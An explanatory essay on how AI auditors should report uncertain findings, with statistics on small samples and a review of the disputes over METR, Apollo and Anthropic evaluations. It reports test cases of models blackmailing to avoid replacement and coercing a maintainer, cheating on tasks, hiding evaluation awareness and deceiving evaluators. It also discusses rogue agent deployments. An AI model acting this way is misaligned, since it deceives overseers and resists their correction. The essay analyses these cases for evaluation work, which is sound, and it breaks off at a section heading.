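# How Auditors Should Report Uncertain Findings About Frontier AI Models

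## What an AI audit is and why its findings are uncertain

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish claims about how safe the models are. A small number of outside auditors, many of whom call themselves evaluators, check those claims or run their own tests on the models. Auditors often finish their work with an unresolved concern, which is a possible problem that they have some evidence for but can neither confirm nor dismiss. They have no common standard for how to handle such concerns in their reports.

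*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks rely on deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper counts a system as frontier if its performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Under its definition, an audit covers deliberate misuse of a model (for cyberattacks, say), unintended harmful behaviour, theft of the model or of user data, and social effects such as addiction. It also covers the company as a whole, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer has used it.

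Much current work falls short of this. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still draw on public information and publicly available products. In ordinary use, "audit" also covers these lighter assessments.

### Who audits, and who reads the results

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how much models can do without human help and how far they speed up AI research itself. Apollo Research looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking tasks, graded from novice to expert, and autonomy tasks such as a simplified form of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models' biological knowledge and laboratory planning. Its scientists also questioned a version of the model by hand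 for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of work, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Nearly all of this work depends on the developer's consent. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations by METR, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Outside evaluators also have no legal mandate. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use them but, as NPR reported, does not require it. A developer can therefore largely decide how much time an auditor has and what the auditor sees.

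The developer is usually the first to read an audit report, and sometimes the one who can act on it fastest. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before a release, and the developers then fixed them. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else, including investors, insurers, journalists and business customers choosing a supplier, would get a summary or a version with the sensitive parts removed.

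A finding can lose its qualifications when others report it. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and added that the true figure might be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The headline of Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentioned only the doubling, and the range appeared in the body of the article.

### Four sources of uncertainty

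The simplest reason for doubt is that there are too few test runs, where a run is one attempt by the model at one task. Auditors work quickly. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, but that it received only four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says that independent work often needs at least 20. Even a developer with plenty of time can observe too few of the events it wants to count. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety document issued with the model, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning seemed to give less warning of one kind of empty promise to users than its predecessor's had. But each data point for the new model rested on only two to five cases, and OpenAI called the apparent decline highly uncertain.

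A short calculation shows how little a clean result can prove. Suppose an auditor puts a model through 100 independent runs of a scenario in which it could do something harmful, and it never does. If the true rate of harmful acts is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

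The auditor can therefore exclude only rates above about 3%. For n runs without an event, the limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3% is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the rate, which may well be zero. But a model that does harm in 1% of runs would still show no harm in 37% of audits of 100 runs.

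A behavior can be too rare for 100 runs to reveal it reliably. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the earlier model. In about 0.25% of cases, the new model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, 100 independent runs would show no cases 78% of the time, and an auditor would need about 1,200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures assume that the runs are independent, and an auditor learns less from 100 repeats of one scenario than from 100 different scenarios.

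Findings are also uncertain when a test does not measure what matters. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper end was so loose because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability stopped. Lee's more fundamental objection is that such tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, while much human work is neither. Safety tests have a similar weakness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

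Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this worse because it may change the model's behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test and may still misbehave in ordinary use. Auditors look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, which sometimes includes remarks that the situation looks like an evaluation. When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6, it found no serious misalignment but many remarks of this kind. There were so many that, in a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, it judged that it could learn little about the model either way without substantial further experiments. OpenAI also names evaluation awareness as a limit on the alignment tests in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

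Auditors may also never see some of the relevant evidence. For its November study of Anthropic, METR had about 15 staff interviews and extensive internal data, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's assessment of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR saw no evidence of significant ones for the next 12 months, but it was "not confident in our current assessment" because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The evidence it didn't see might have changed its view again. Readers of the public version see even less, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

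Even when an auditor has the evidence, it sometimes fits more than one explanation. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The three figures come from the same runs and differ only in how they treat cheating. A cheating run might mean that the model could not do the task honestly, or only that it took a shortcut. METR called none of the three figures robust.

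Apollo Research faced a similar uncertainty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which remarked on being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The model may have noticed tests less often, or, as OpenAI's system card cautions, it may have noticed them without saying so. METR applied the same reasoning to misbehaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught them, but it warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying if training had taught it to evade detection.

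More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from having too few runs. Ten thousand clean runs would lower the limit in the example from 3% to 0.03%, but that limit applies to the test conditions, and a model that recognises those conditions may act differently outside them. More runs also don't give auditors access to files the company has withheld, and they may not help auditors choose between competing explanations. If a model that overlooks tests and a model that hides its awareness of them would both stay silent in 98% of runs, another silent run doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

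Each of these problems needs its own remedy: more realistic tests, wider access, or an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. Wider access can make a difference. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits deeper access at four companies with letting METR state a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. However, METR wrote the report for its funders and had an interest in saying so.

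### Confidence, severity and the two errors

Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a finding. Severity is how much harm would follow if a concern were real. People easily confuse the two because a frightening possibility feels more pressing than a dull one with better evidence. Both also differ from frequency, since an auditor can be very sure that a fault is rare, or quite unsure whether a common one exists. OpenAI keeps severity separate from frequency in its monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol, where it grades the severity of each incident from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking. Grade 4 applies only to acts that belong to a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI has not observed in this model.

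An auditor can state both confidence and severity in one sentence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. "Plausibly" states the confidence, while "small" and the limit on robustness help indicate the severity, so a summary that mentions only a "rogue deployment" omits both.

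Finding that the evidence does not establish a claim is also different from finding that the claim is false. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the level of risk. METR was judging the argument, and the conclusion might still have been right. In November, after seeing internal data and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said that the public version understated how fast progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This time METR disputed the account itself, which required evidence of its own.

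The distinction applies to good news too. "We found no harmful behaviour" describes a set of runs, whereas "the model does not behave harmfully" describes the model, and the rule of three shows how much the two can differ. A reader who takes the first to mean the second has false reassurance, the belief that a model is safer than the evidence warrants. This can lead a customer to give a model access it should not have, or a regulator to direct its attention elsewhere. The opposite error is a false alarm, a reported concern that turns out not to be real. OpenAI would have raised one if it had reported the decline in its two-to-five-case comparison as a fact and larger samples had then shown no decline. False alarms waste developers' time and money, and may damage the auditor's credibility.

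If an auditor reports more doubtful concerns, it will catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms, so it cannot eliminate both kinds of error with the evidence it has. There are four main positions on what to do. The first is that auditors should publish only well-supported findings. The second is that they should also publish unresolved concerns, with their confidence in each. The third is that they should tell developers and regulators more than they tell the public. The fourth is that they should reflect the doubt in their overall conclusion, by qualifying it or declining to give one.

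## The case for publishing only well-supported findings

On the first view, an auditor should publish a concern only when it could defend the evidence to a sceptical expert. It should keep weaker concerns in its files, or send them to the developer as questions, until more tests settle them. The main argument is that auditors of frontier models have no legal powers and so depend on their reputation. A developer or a minister acts on a warning largely because the auditor's earlier ones held up. If a published warning turns out to be wrong, critics can use it to dismiss the next one, even if that one is right.

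Publishing weakly supported findings can also be unfair to the company. A named company may lose customers over a suspicion it cannot disprove, and auditors form most of their suspicions about companies that have given them access, so the more open company can look more dangerous. Anthropic published a full system card when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, while Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for late or missing ones. Anthropic's card described a test in which the model attempted blackmail, and the headlines that followed were about Anthropic.

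People who take this view also expect others to drop the caveats when they repeat tentative results, as a headline did with METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. A developer that feels wronged can also refuse the auditor access to its next model. The auditor then cannot follow up its old concern and is less likely to discover new ones.

### What METR left out

METR wrote in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that it had sometimes left out unflattering points that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment."

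A claim had to meet both conditions, so the description excluded weak claims about the risk of a rogue deployment and solid claims of little relevance. METR's practice was therefore narrower than a rule of publishing only well-supported findings. METR published its central conclusion about rogue deployments even though that conclusion was uncertain.

But METR did not present these omissions as purely a matter of evidence. The sentence comes from a passage about its need for strong working relationships with companies, which also influenced the terms on which they could withdraw or redact material. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies. It says it still stands by its claims and conclusions. Readers have to take that partly on trust, since METR did not publish how many claims it dropped or which companies they concerned. The passage is good evidence that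 an auditor feels pressure to keep its access, but it does not report that any company had withdrawn access over a contested claim.

### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a more general argument for strict standards. It compares research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such moments without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to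 see. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in work on scheming. The system card for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, described how the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, or that the model could not browse the web, so the researcher browsed for it. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

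Another complaint is that some studies lack controls. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities from evaluators, but they could not rule out that the models were simply following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. However, the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

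Summerfield and colleagues also object to overstated interpretation and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as scheming. One paper reported that models could sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models "often know when they are being evaluated." They reply that a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

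Supporters of this standard argue that caveats do not stop readers from overstating weak findings. Apollo Research opened a note on evaluation awareness by warning that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper. Others later cited such notes as stronger evidence than the methods justified.

This is an argument for better evidence and more modest wording, and only partly for withholding findings. Summerfield and colleagues accept that releasing rough findings early is sometimes warranted, though they think the field puts too much emphasis on speed. They also say that current methods cannot support "strong claims either way", which rules out confidently stating that today's models do not scheme.

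They reject the idea that catastrophic stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. They argue that letting the importance of an outcome influence how evidence is assessed encourages groupthink, and that work lacking credibility damages the whole field. They are right that confidence should not rise because a possibility is frightening. But an auditor can call a concern weakly supported and still decide that it is severe enough to mention.

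The critics had written that their criticisms did not apply to every paper and that they did not mean to dismiss the risk. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, nevertheless took the critique to show that such evaluations rest on a flawed method designed to win headlines.

### Anthropic's blackmail test and its coverage

One test that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, first described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, shows what can happen to a finding after publication. Anthropic's researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new system shared the model's values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of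 runs. In the next paragraph, Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. It added that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision-makers.

The fuller study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, followed in June 2025 and covered 16 models from several developers. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also removed harmless alternatives, for example by implying that the chief executive was unreachable. The table gives some of the results, each from 100 runs.

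| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with the threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

No model attempted blackmail in a control version without the threat or the conflicting goal. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect such scenarios to be common for current models, and that the study "in no way suggested" that models were inclined to blackmail spontaneously.

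The researchers built the test to show vividly that the behaviour was possible. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that he wanted to educate people about the risks with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers.

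Early coverage was more careful in the text than in the headlines. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explained that the model had been given only two choices and preferred ethical options when it had more. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure without that condition. When the larger study came out, Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's admission that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm. Transformer said most coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. The finding also came up in Congress, and a Lawfare commentary presented it as support for long-standing warnings about rogue AI.

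A year later, the retellings were less accurate. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reported that Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said on television in April 2026 that every model had burrowed into systems it had no authority to enter. But in the blackmail scenario, the researchers had given the model full access to the company's email. In May, after Anthropic had traced the behaviour partly to internet text that portrays AI as evil, Siddell (2026) wrote in GB News' *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* that the system had turned evil from reading too much science fiction. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* covered the same explanation but kept the context, pointing out that the executive in the test did not exist.

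This history supports the prediction that caveats get lost, but the main result would probably have met a high standard of evidence. The model blackmailed in 96 of 100 runs (95% confidence interval roughly 90% to 98%), and the behaviour recurred across models from several companies. Readers lost track of the condition attached to that rate, but this doesn't make the evidence weaker. Auditors could try to prevent this by stating the condition in the same sentence as the rate, though a headline writer can still cut it.

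Anthropic's own wording was too strong in places. The company concluded that the harmful behaviours emerged "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". Yet in the same study, it said it was unclear how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. It also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. Under a stricter standard, Anthropic would have reported the blackmail rates but left out the confident claim about motives.

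### The researchers' defence

Lynch told Transformer that the researchers never instructed a model to commit blackmail, since every scenario left it free to accept replacement. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, argued that they had put the artificial set-up at the front of their discussion and were not necessarily to blame for misreadings. Sören Mindermann, another co-author, agreed that machine-learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but said fast, less rigorous exploration would remain necessary because the models change so quickly.

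Contrived tests can also reveal harmful acts that are possible but too rare to show up in surveys of ordinary use. An auditor may never see such an act without constructing the circumstances that bring it out. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and suggests timing how long people need to elicit the behaviour. That would give readers some idea of how hard it was to produce.

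Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal possible dangers, but they want to know whether the behaviour recurs. They compare this to tennis, where a player who wrongly calls one serve out could have made a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls suggests cheating. Their objection applies less to the blackmail study than to the TaskRabbit story, because Anthropic ran each condition 100 times, included a control and released its code. But the study does not show how often anything similar would happen in ordinary use.

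In the Fox Business interview, Sacks called the study irresponsible. He said that it had taken more than 200 attempts at the prompt and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that comes close. After a volunteer maintaining a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This was coercion, but it did not involve the secret information that blackmail requires, and a single incident is little evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

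The follow-up study also shows how to publish contrived findings with more care. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model to estimate how often the behaviour occurred, and reported confidence intervals. They warned that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. They also disclosed that they had searched for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models, so a model's low rate might only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail.

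### Whether reassuring claims face the same bar

A serious objection to a high bar is that auditors may apply it only to bad news. Suppose an auditor has six independent pieces of evidence about a possible fault in a model. Three are each twice as likely to turn up if the fault exists, and the other three are each twice as likely if it does not. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all six stays at 50%, because the evidence cancels out. If the auditor withholds the worrying three as too weak and publishes the reassuring three, the odds fall to 1 to 8, and the reader puts the chance of a fault at about 11%. The reader is falsely reassured even though everything in the report is accurate. A general warning that the auditor omits weak concerns doesn't let the reader correct for this, because the reader doesn't know how many were omitted.

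In its statement, METR mentions omitting unflattering claims but does not mention omitting reassuring ones. This does not show that it used a double standard, and it has scrutinized reassuring claims elsewhere. METR published its criticism of the reassuring conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report, and later released both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

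The system card for Claude Opus 4 has more direct evidence of a problem than of the later improvement. Apollo Research tested an early version of the model, found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed the result largely to the model's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a fault the company later addressed. It had no results from the same tests on the final version, but it believed from similar scenarios that this version behaved roughly like other models already in use. Anthropic disclosed that it had inferred the improvement, which lets readers give the reassurance less weight.

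Requiring the same confidence for both kinds of claim would remove the bias in the six-piece example, because the auditor would leave out all six pieces and the reader would stay at 50%. The rule would also make reassurance harder to publish. A few clear transcripts can establish that a model is capable of blackmail in some scenario, but no number of clean runs can establish that it never will be. An auditor who followed the rule would replace many statements about the model's safety with descriptions of the tests.

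Companies have much more reason to dispute unflattering claims than flattering ones. The four companies in METR's pilot saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. In this kind of review, a weak reassuring claim may pass because nobody challenged it. An auditor could reduce this risk by assigning one of its own staff to argue against reassuring claims.

The other difficulty is that when an auditor omits weak claims of both kinds, the report lists no problem, and a customer may conclude that the auditor found nothing to worry about. Holding both kinds to the same standard therefore answers the objection only if the auditor also tells readers that it left claims out, roughly how many, and whether they were mostly worrying or reassuring. A company could hardly call such a count an accusation, but it would lead readers to ask what the omitted concerns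 were.

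## The case for publishing unresolved concerns

On the second view, the auditor should publish each unresolved concern that is likely and severe enough to matter, say how weak the evidence is, and let readers decide how much weight to give the concern. The argument for this is based partly on what readers can infer when a report mentions no problem, and partly on how often auditors misjudge their own evidence.

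### What a silent report tells a reader

If an audit report does not mention deception, the auditor may have looked for it and found none, found some signs and left them out, or never looked. The reader should trust the model to a different degree in each case, but cannot tell from the report which one applies.

A made-up example shows how little such a report may be worth. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that an auditor publishes only strong findings. It obtains a strong finding for 20% of dangerous models, because danger is hard to prove in a short test, and mistakenly for 1% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the auditor reports a problem in 20 of them. The other 80 receive a silent report, as do 891 of the 900 safe models. The chance that a model with a silent report is dangerous is therefore

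80 / (80 + 891) ≈ 8.2%.

The reader started at 10%, so silence lowers their estimate of the risk by less than two percentage points. A published finding is far more informative because it raises that estimate to 20 in 29, or 69%.

Now suppose that the auditor also has an unresolved concern about 50 of the remaining dangerous models and 90 of the remaining safe ones.

| What the auditor has | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
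|---|---|---|---|
| A strong finding | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| An unresolved concern | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Neither | 30 | 801 | 3.6% |

If the auditor publishes only strong findings, readers cannot tell the last two rows apart and must assign every model in them a risk of 8.2%. If it also publishes its unresolved concerns, customers can be more careful with the 140 models in the middle row, and the estimated risk for the other 831 falls to 3.6%. This also benefits developers who receive a clean report, because the report becomes stronger evidence that their model is safe.

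However, 90 of the 140 published concerns in the table are false alarms, which leave developers answering for faults that their models do not have. Setting a reporting threshold means deciding how likely a concern must be to justify this burden. Readers also learn almost nothing from published concerns if the auditor's suspicions arise about as often for safe models as for dangerous ones.

Readers are worst off when they do not know the auditor's policy. A customer who wrongly assumes that the auditor publishes all its concerns will infer a risk of 3.6% from a report that mentions none, less than half the true figure of 8.2%. If the model is one of the 140, the risk based on the auditor's own files is 36%.

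### Why readers don't always treat silence as bad news

Economists have a well-known reason to expect readers to protect themselves. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost, but cannot fake the proof. If buyers assume that an unproven product is of average quality, sellers with better products gain by proving it. This lowers the average quality of the products that remain unproven, so the best of the remaining sellers now gain by offering proof too. This continues until only sellers with the worst products have any reason to withhold proof. Buyers who understand this assume that a seller who offers no proof has a product of the worst quality.

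In an audit, the developer is the closest counterpart to the seller. It wants its model to look safe and often has a say in what the auditor publishes. A developer that knew of a clean result on deception would want it in the report, so readers should be suspicious if the report doesn't include one.

This reasoning weakens when readers don't know whether anyone has the information, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that only half of sellers know their own product's quality. Sellers who don't know it must stay silent, and their products average 50. Sellers who know it stay silent only if it is below v, the value that buyers put on a silent seller's product. Buyers judge correctly on average, so v must equal the average quality among all silent sellers:

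v = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (v/100) × (v/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (v/100)]

The solution is v ≈ 41. Informed sellers with products worse than 41 stay silent, and buyers treat their products as 41s because they cannot distinguish these sellers from those who know nothing. If 90% of sellers were informed, v would fall to about 24, and if all were, it would fall to zero.

Frontier auditing is closer to Dye's case, because readers often can't tell what an auditor was able to examine. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside bodies, for how fully they described the context of the work. Only seven specified what resources the evaluators had, such as their level of access to the model, computing power and time. Only three gave details of how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts,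 and those details were mostly about people recruited as a human comparison group. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, so current practice may be better.

Even an attentive reader may have to trust that a report is complete. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the company's August 2026 account of its own risks moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of an outside audit have to make the same assumption about the auditor.

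An auditor can make omissions easier to notice by committing to a list of questions in advance. METR has proposed questions that developers could work with it to answer publicly, such as whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. If every report answered the same questions, a missing answer would stand out. However, an auditor could still answer a question and leave out an observation that it considered too weak.

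### When the auditor may be wrong

An auditor that leaves out a weak concern is relying on its own judgement that the concern would mislead people more than inform them. METR discussed the risk of such judgements in an August 2025 note on scientific communication. If a research group tells readers only what it thinks they should conclude, they depend on the group being right, and METR wrote that its own worldview is surely often wrong in systematic ways. If the group instead publishes exactly what it observed and leaves the interpretation to readers, hurried readers are more likely to misunderstand. METR tries to strike a balance by giving the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. It writes summaries because otherwise people who know less about the work would write them.

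The note's main example is METR's trial of AI coding tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed it had made them faster. METR suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models, and the result was in some tension with METR's own research showing rapid progress in AI. METR therefore considered leading with the more robust finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. It decided to put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it had measured a real effect, and it added details such as the number of programmers and their experience.

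METR (2026) then ran a follow-up with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR called this "only very weak evidence" of how much had changed. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

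METR's suspicion about later models now looks right, but METR could not have known this in 2025, so the outcome doesn't support letting auditors choose the takeaway. If it had mentioned only that programmers overestimate the benefit of AI, readers could not have compared the later results with the earlier slowdown. They would also have missed a result that counted against METR's general view of AI progress.

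The follow-up is the closer parallel to an unresolved concern, since METR published it while calling the data unreliable. METR explained which way the data were probably biased and described designs that might work better, including shorter, more intensive experiments and a return to fixed tasks. In May 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) said there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

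Other people misread the follow-up in opposite directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected posts claiming that METR had shown an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, described the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's wording may have added to the confusion, since a reader could take "a speedup of -18%" for a slowdown. METR's short version, in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), also put the result more strongly than the full account did. It described the data as suggesting "material acceleration", though it added that the method had become unreliable.

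These misreadings support the first view's warning about caveats. But a reader who doubts a summary can check it against the full account, as Bowley did, and nobody can check a concern that the auditor never published. An auditor that drops a concern because it seems implausible is also trusting the worldview that the concern might correct. The same worldview will influence any probability the auditor publishes, so the auditor should publish the evidence as well.

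### Whether evaluations reassure people too much

Some campaigners for stricter AI regulation object to evaluations more fundamentally. They argue that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody proves a particular model is dangerous, so every inconclusive report favours the company. They think companies should have to prove that their work is safe. They also point out that evaluators rely on companies for access, and that many used to work at those companies. When such evaluators don't mention the gravest risks, officials may take their silence as independent evidence that there is no urgency. Even an accurate statement that a model cannot yet cause some catastrophe could make people complacent about the next model.

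Developers hope for some reassurance from outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says these assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims" and add independence and expertise.

Evaluators and their defenders have several replies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. METR's refusal of payment and its unwelcome conclusion about rogue deployments also count against the charge. Defenders add that governments can hardly require tests that nobody knows how to run, so evaluators are helping to make regulation possible. Some of the evaluators' restraint also comes from the terms of access. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post whose author had just run a public assessment of loss-of-control risk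 at AI companies, complains that current norms require evaluators such as METR to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share.

These replies answer the charge of bad faith better than the charge of false reassurance. A general statement that no system has been shown to be safe doesn't help a reader judge a particular model. Publishing unresolved concerns would help more, because readers would see evidence of danger that falls short of proof. It would not settle who should bear the burden of proof, which is a question for legislators. The critics' evidence that officials are reassured is weak because it comes mostly from their own conversations with policymakers.

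### Lessons from intelligence and climate science

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have long had to report conclusions they cannot prove. US analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which ties words for likelihood to probability ranges. For example, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Analysts must also explain the basis for their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. Where appropriate, they should say what new information would change their assessment.

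The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its authors similar guidance in 2010. They rate their confidence in a finding by the quality, quantity and agreement of the evidence, and they express likelihood separately, as a probability. They should report low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they are including them. This is close to the second view, but it adds the condition that the concern be severe.

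The same likelihood can be stated with high or low confidence. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about a lawsuit might also give the plaintiff a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because a look at the evidence could change that estimate a great deal. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers may confuse them.

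Reporting systems can define the same probability word differently. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so an auditor who borrows the word should print the number beside it. Readers may still misunderstand it.

### What the AI guidance adds

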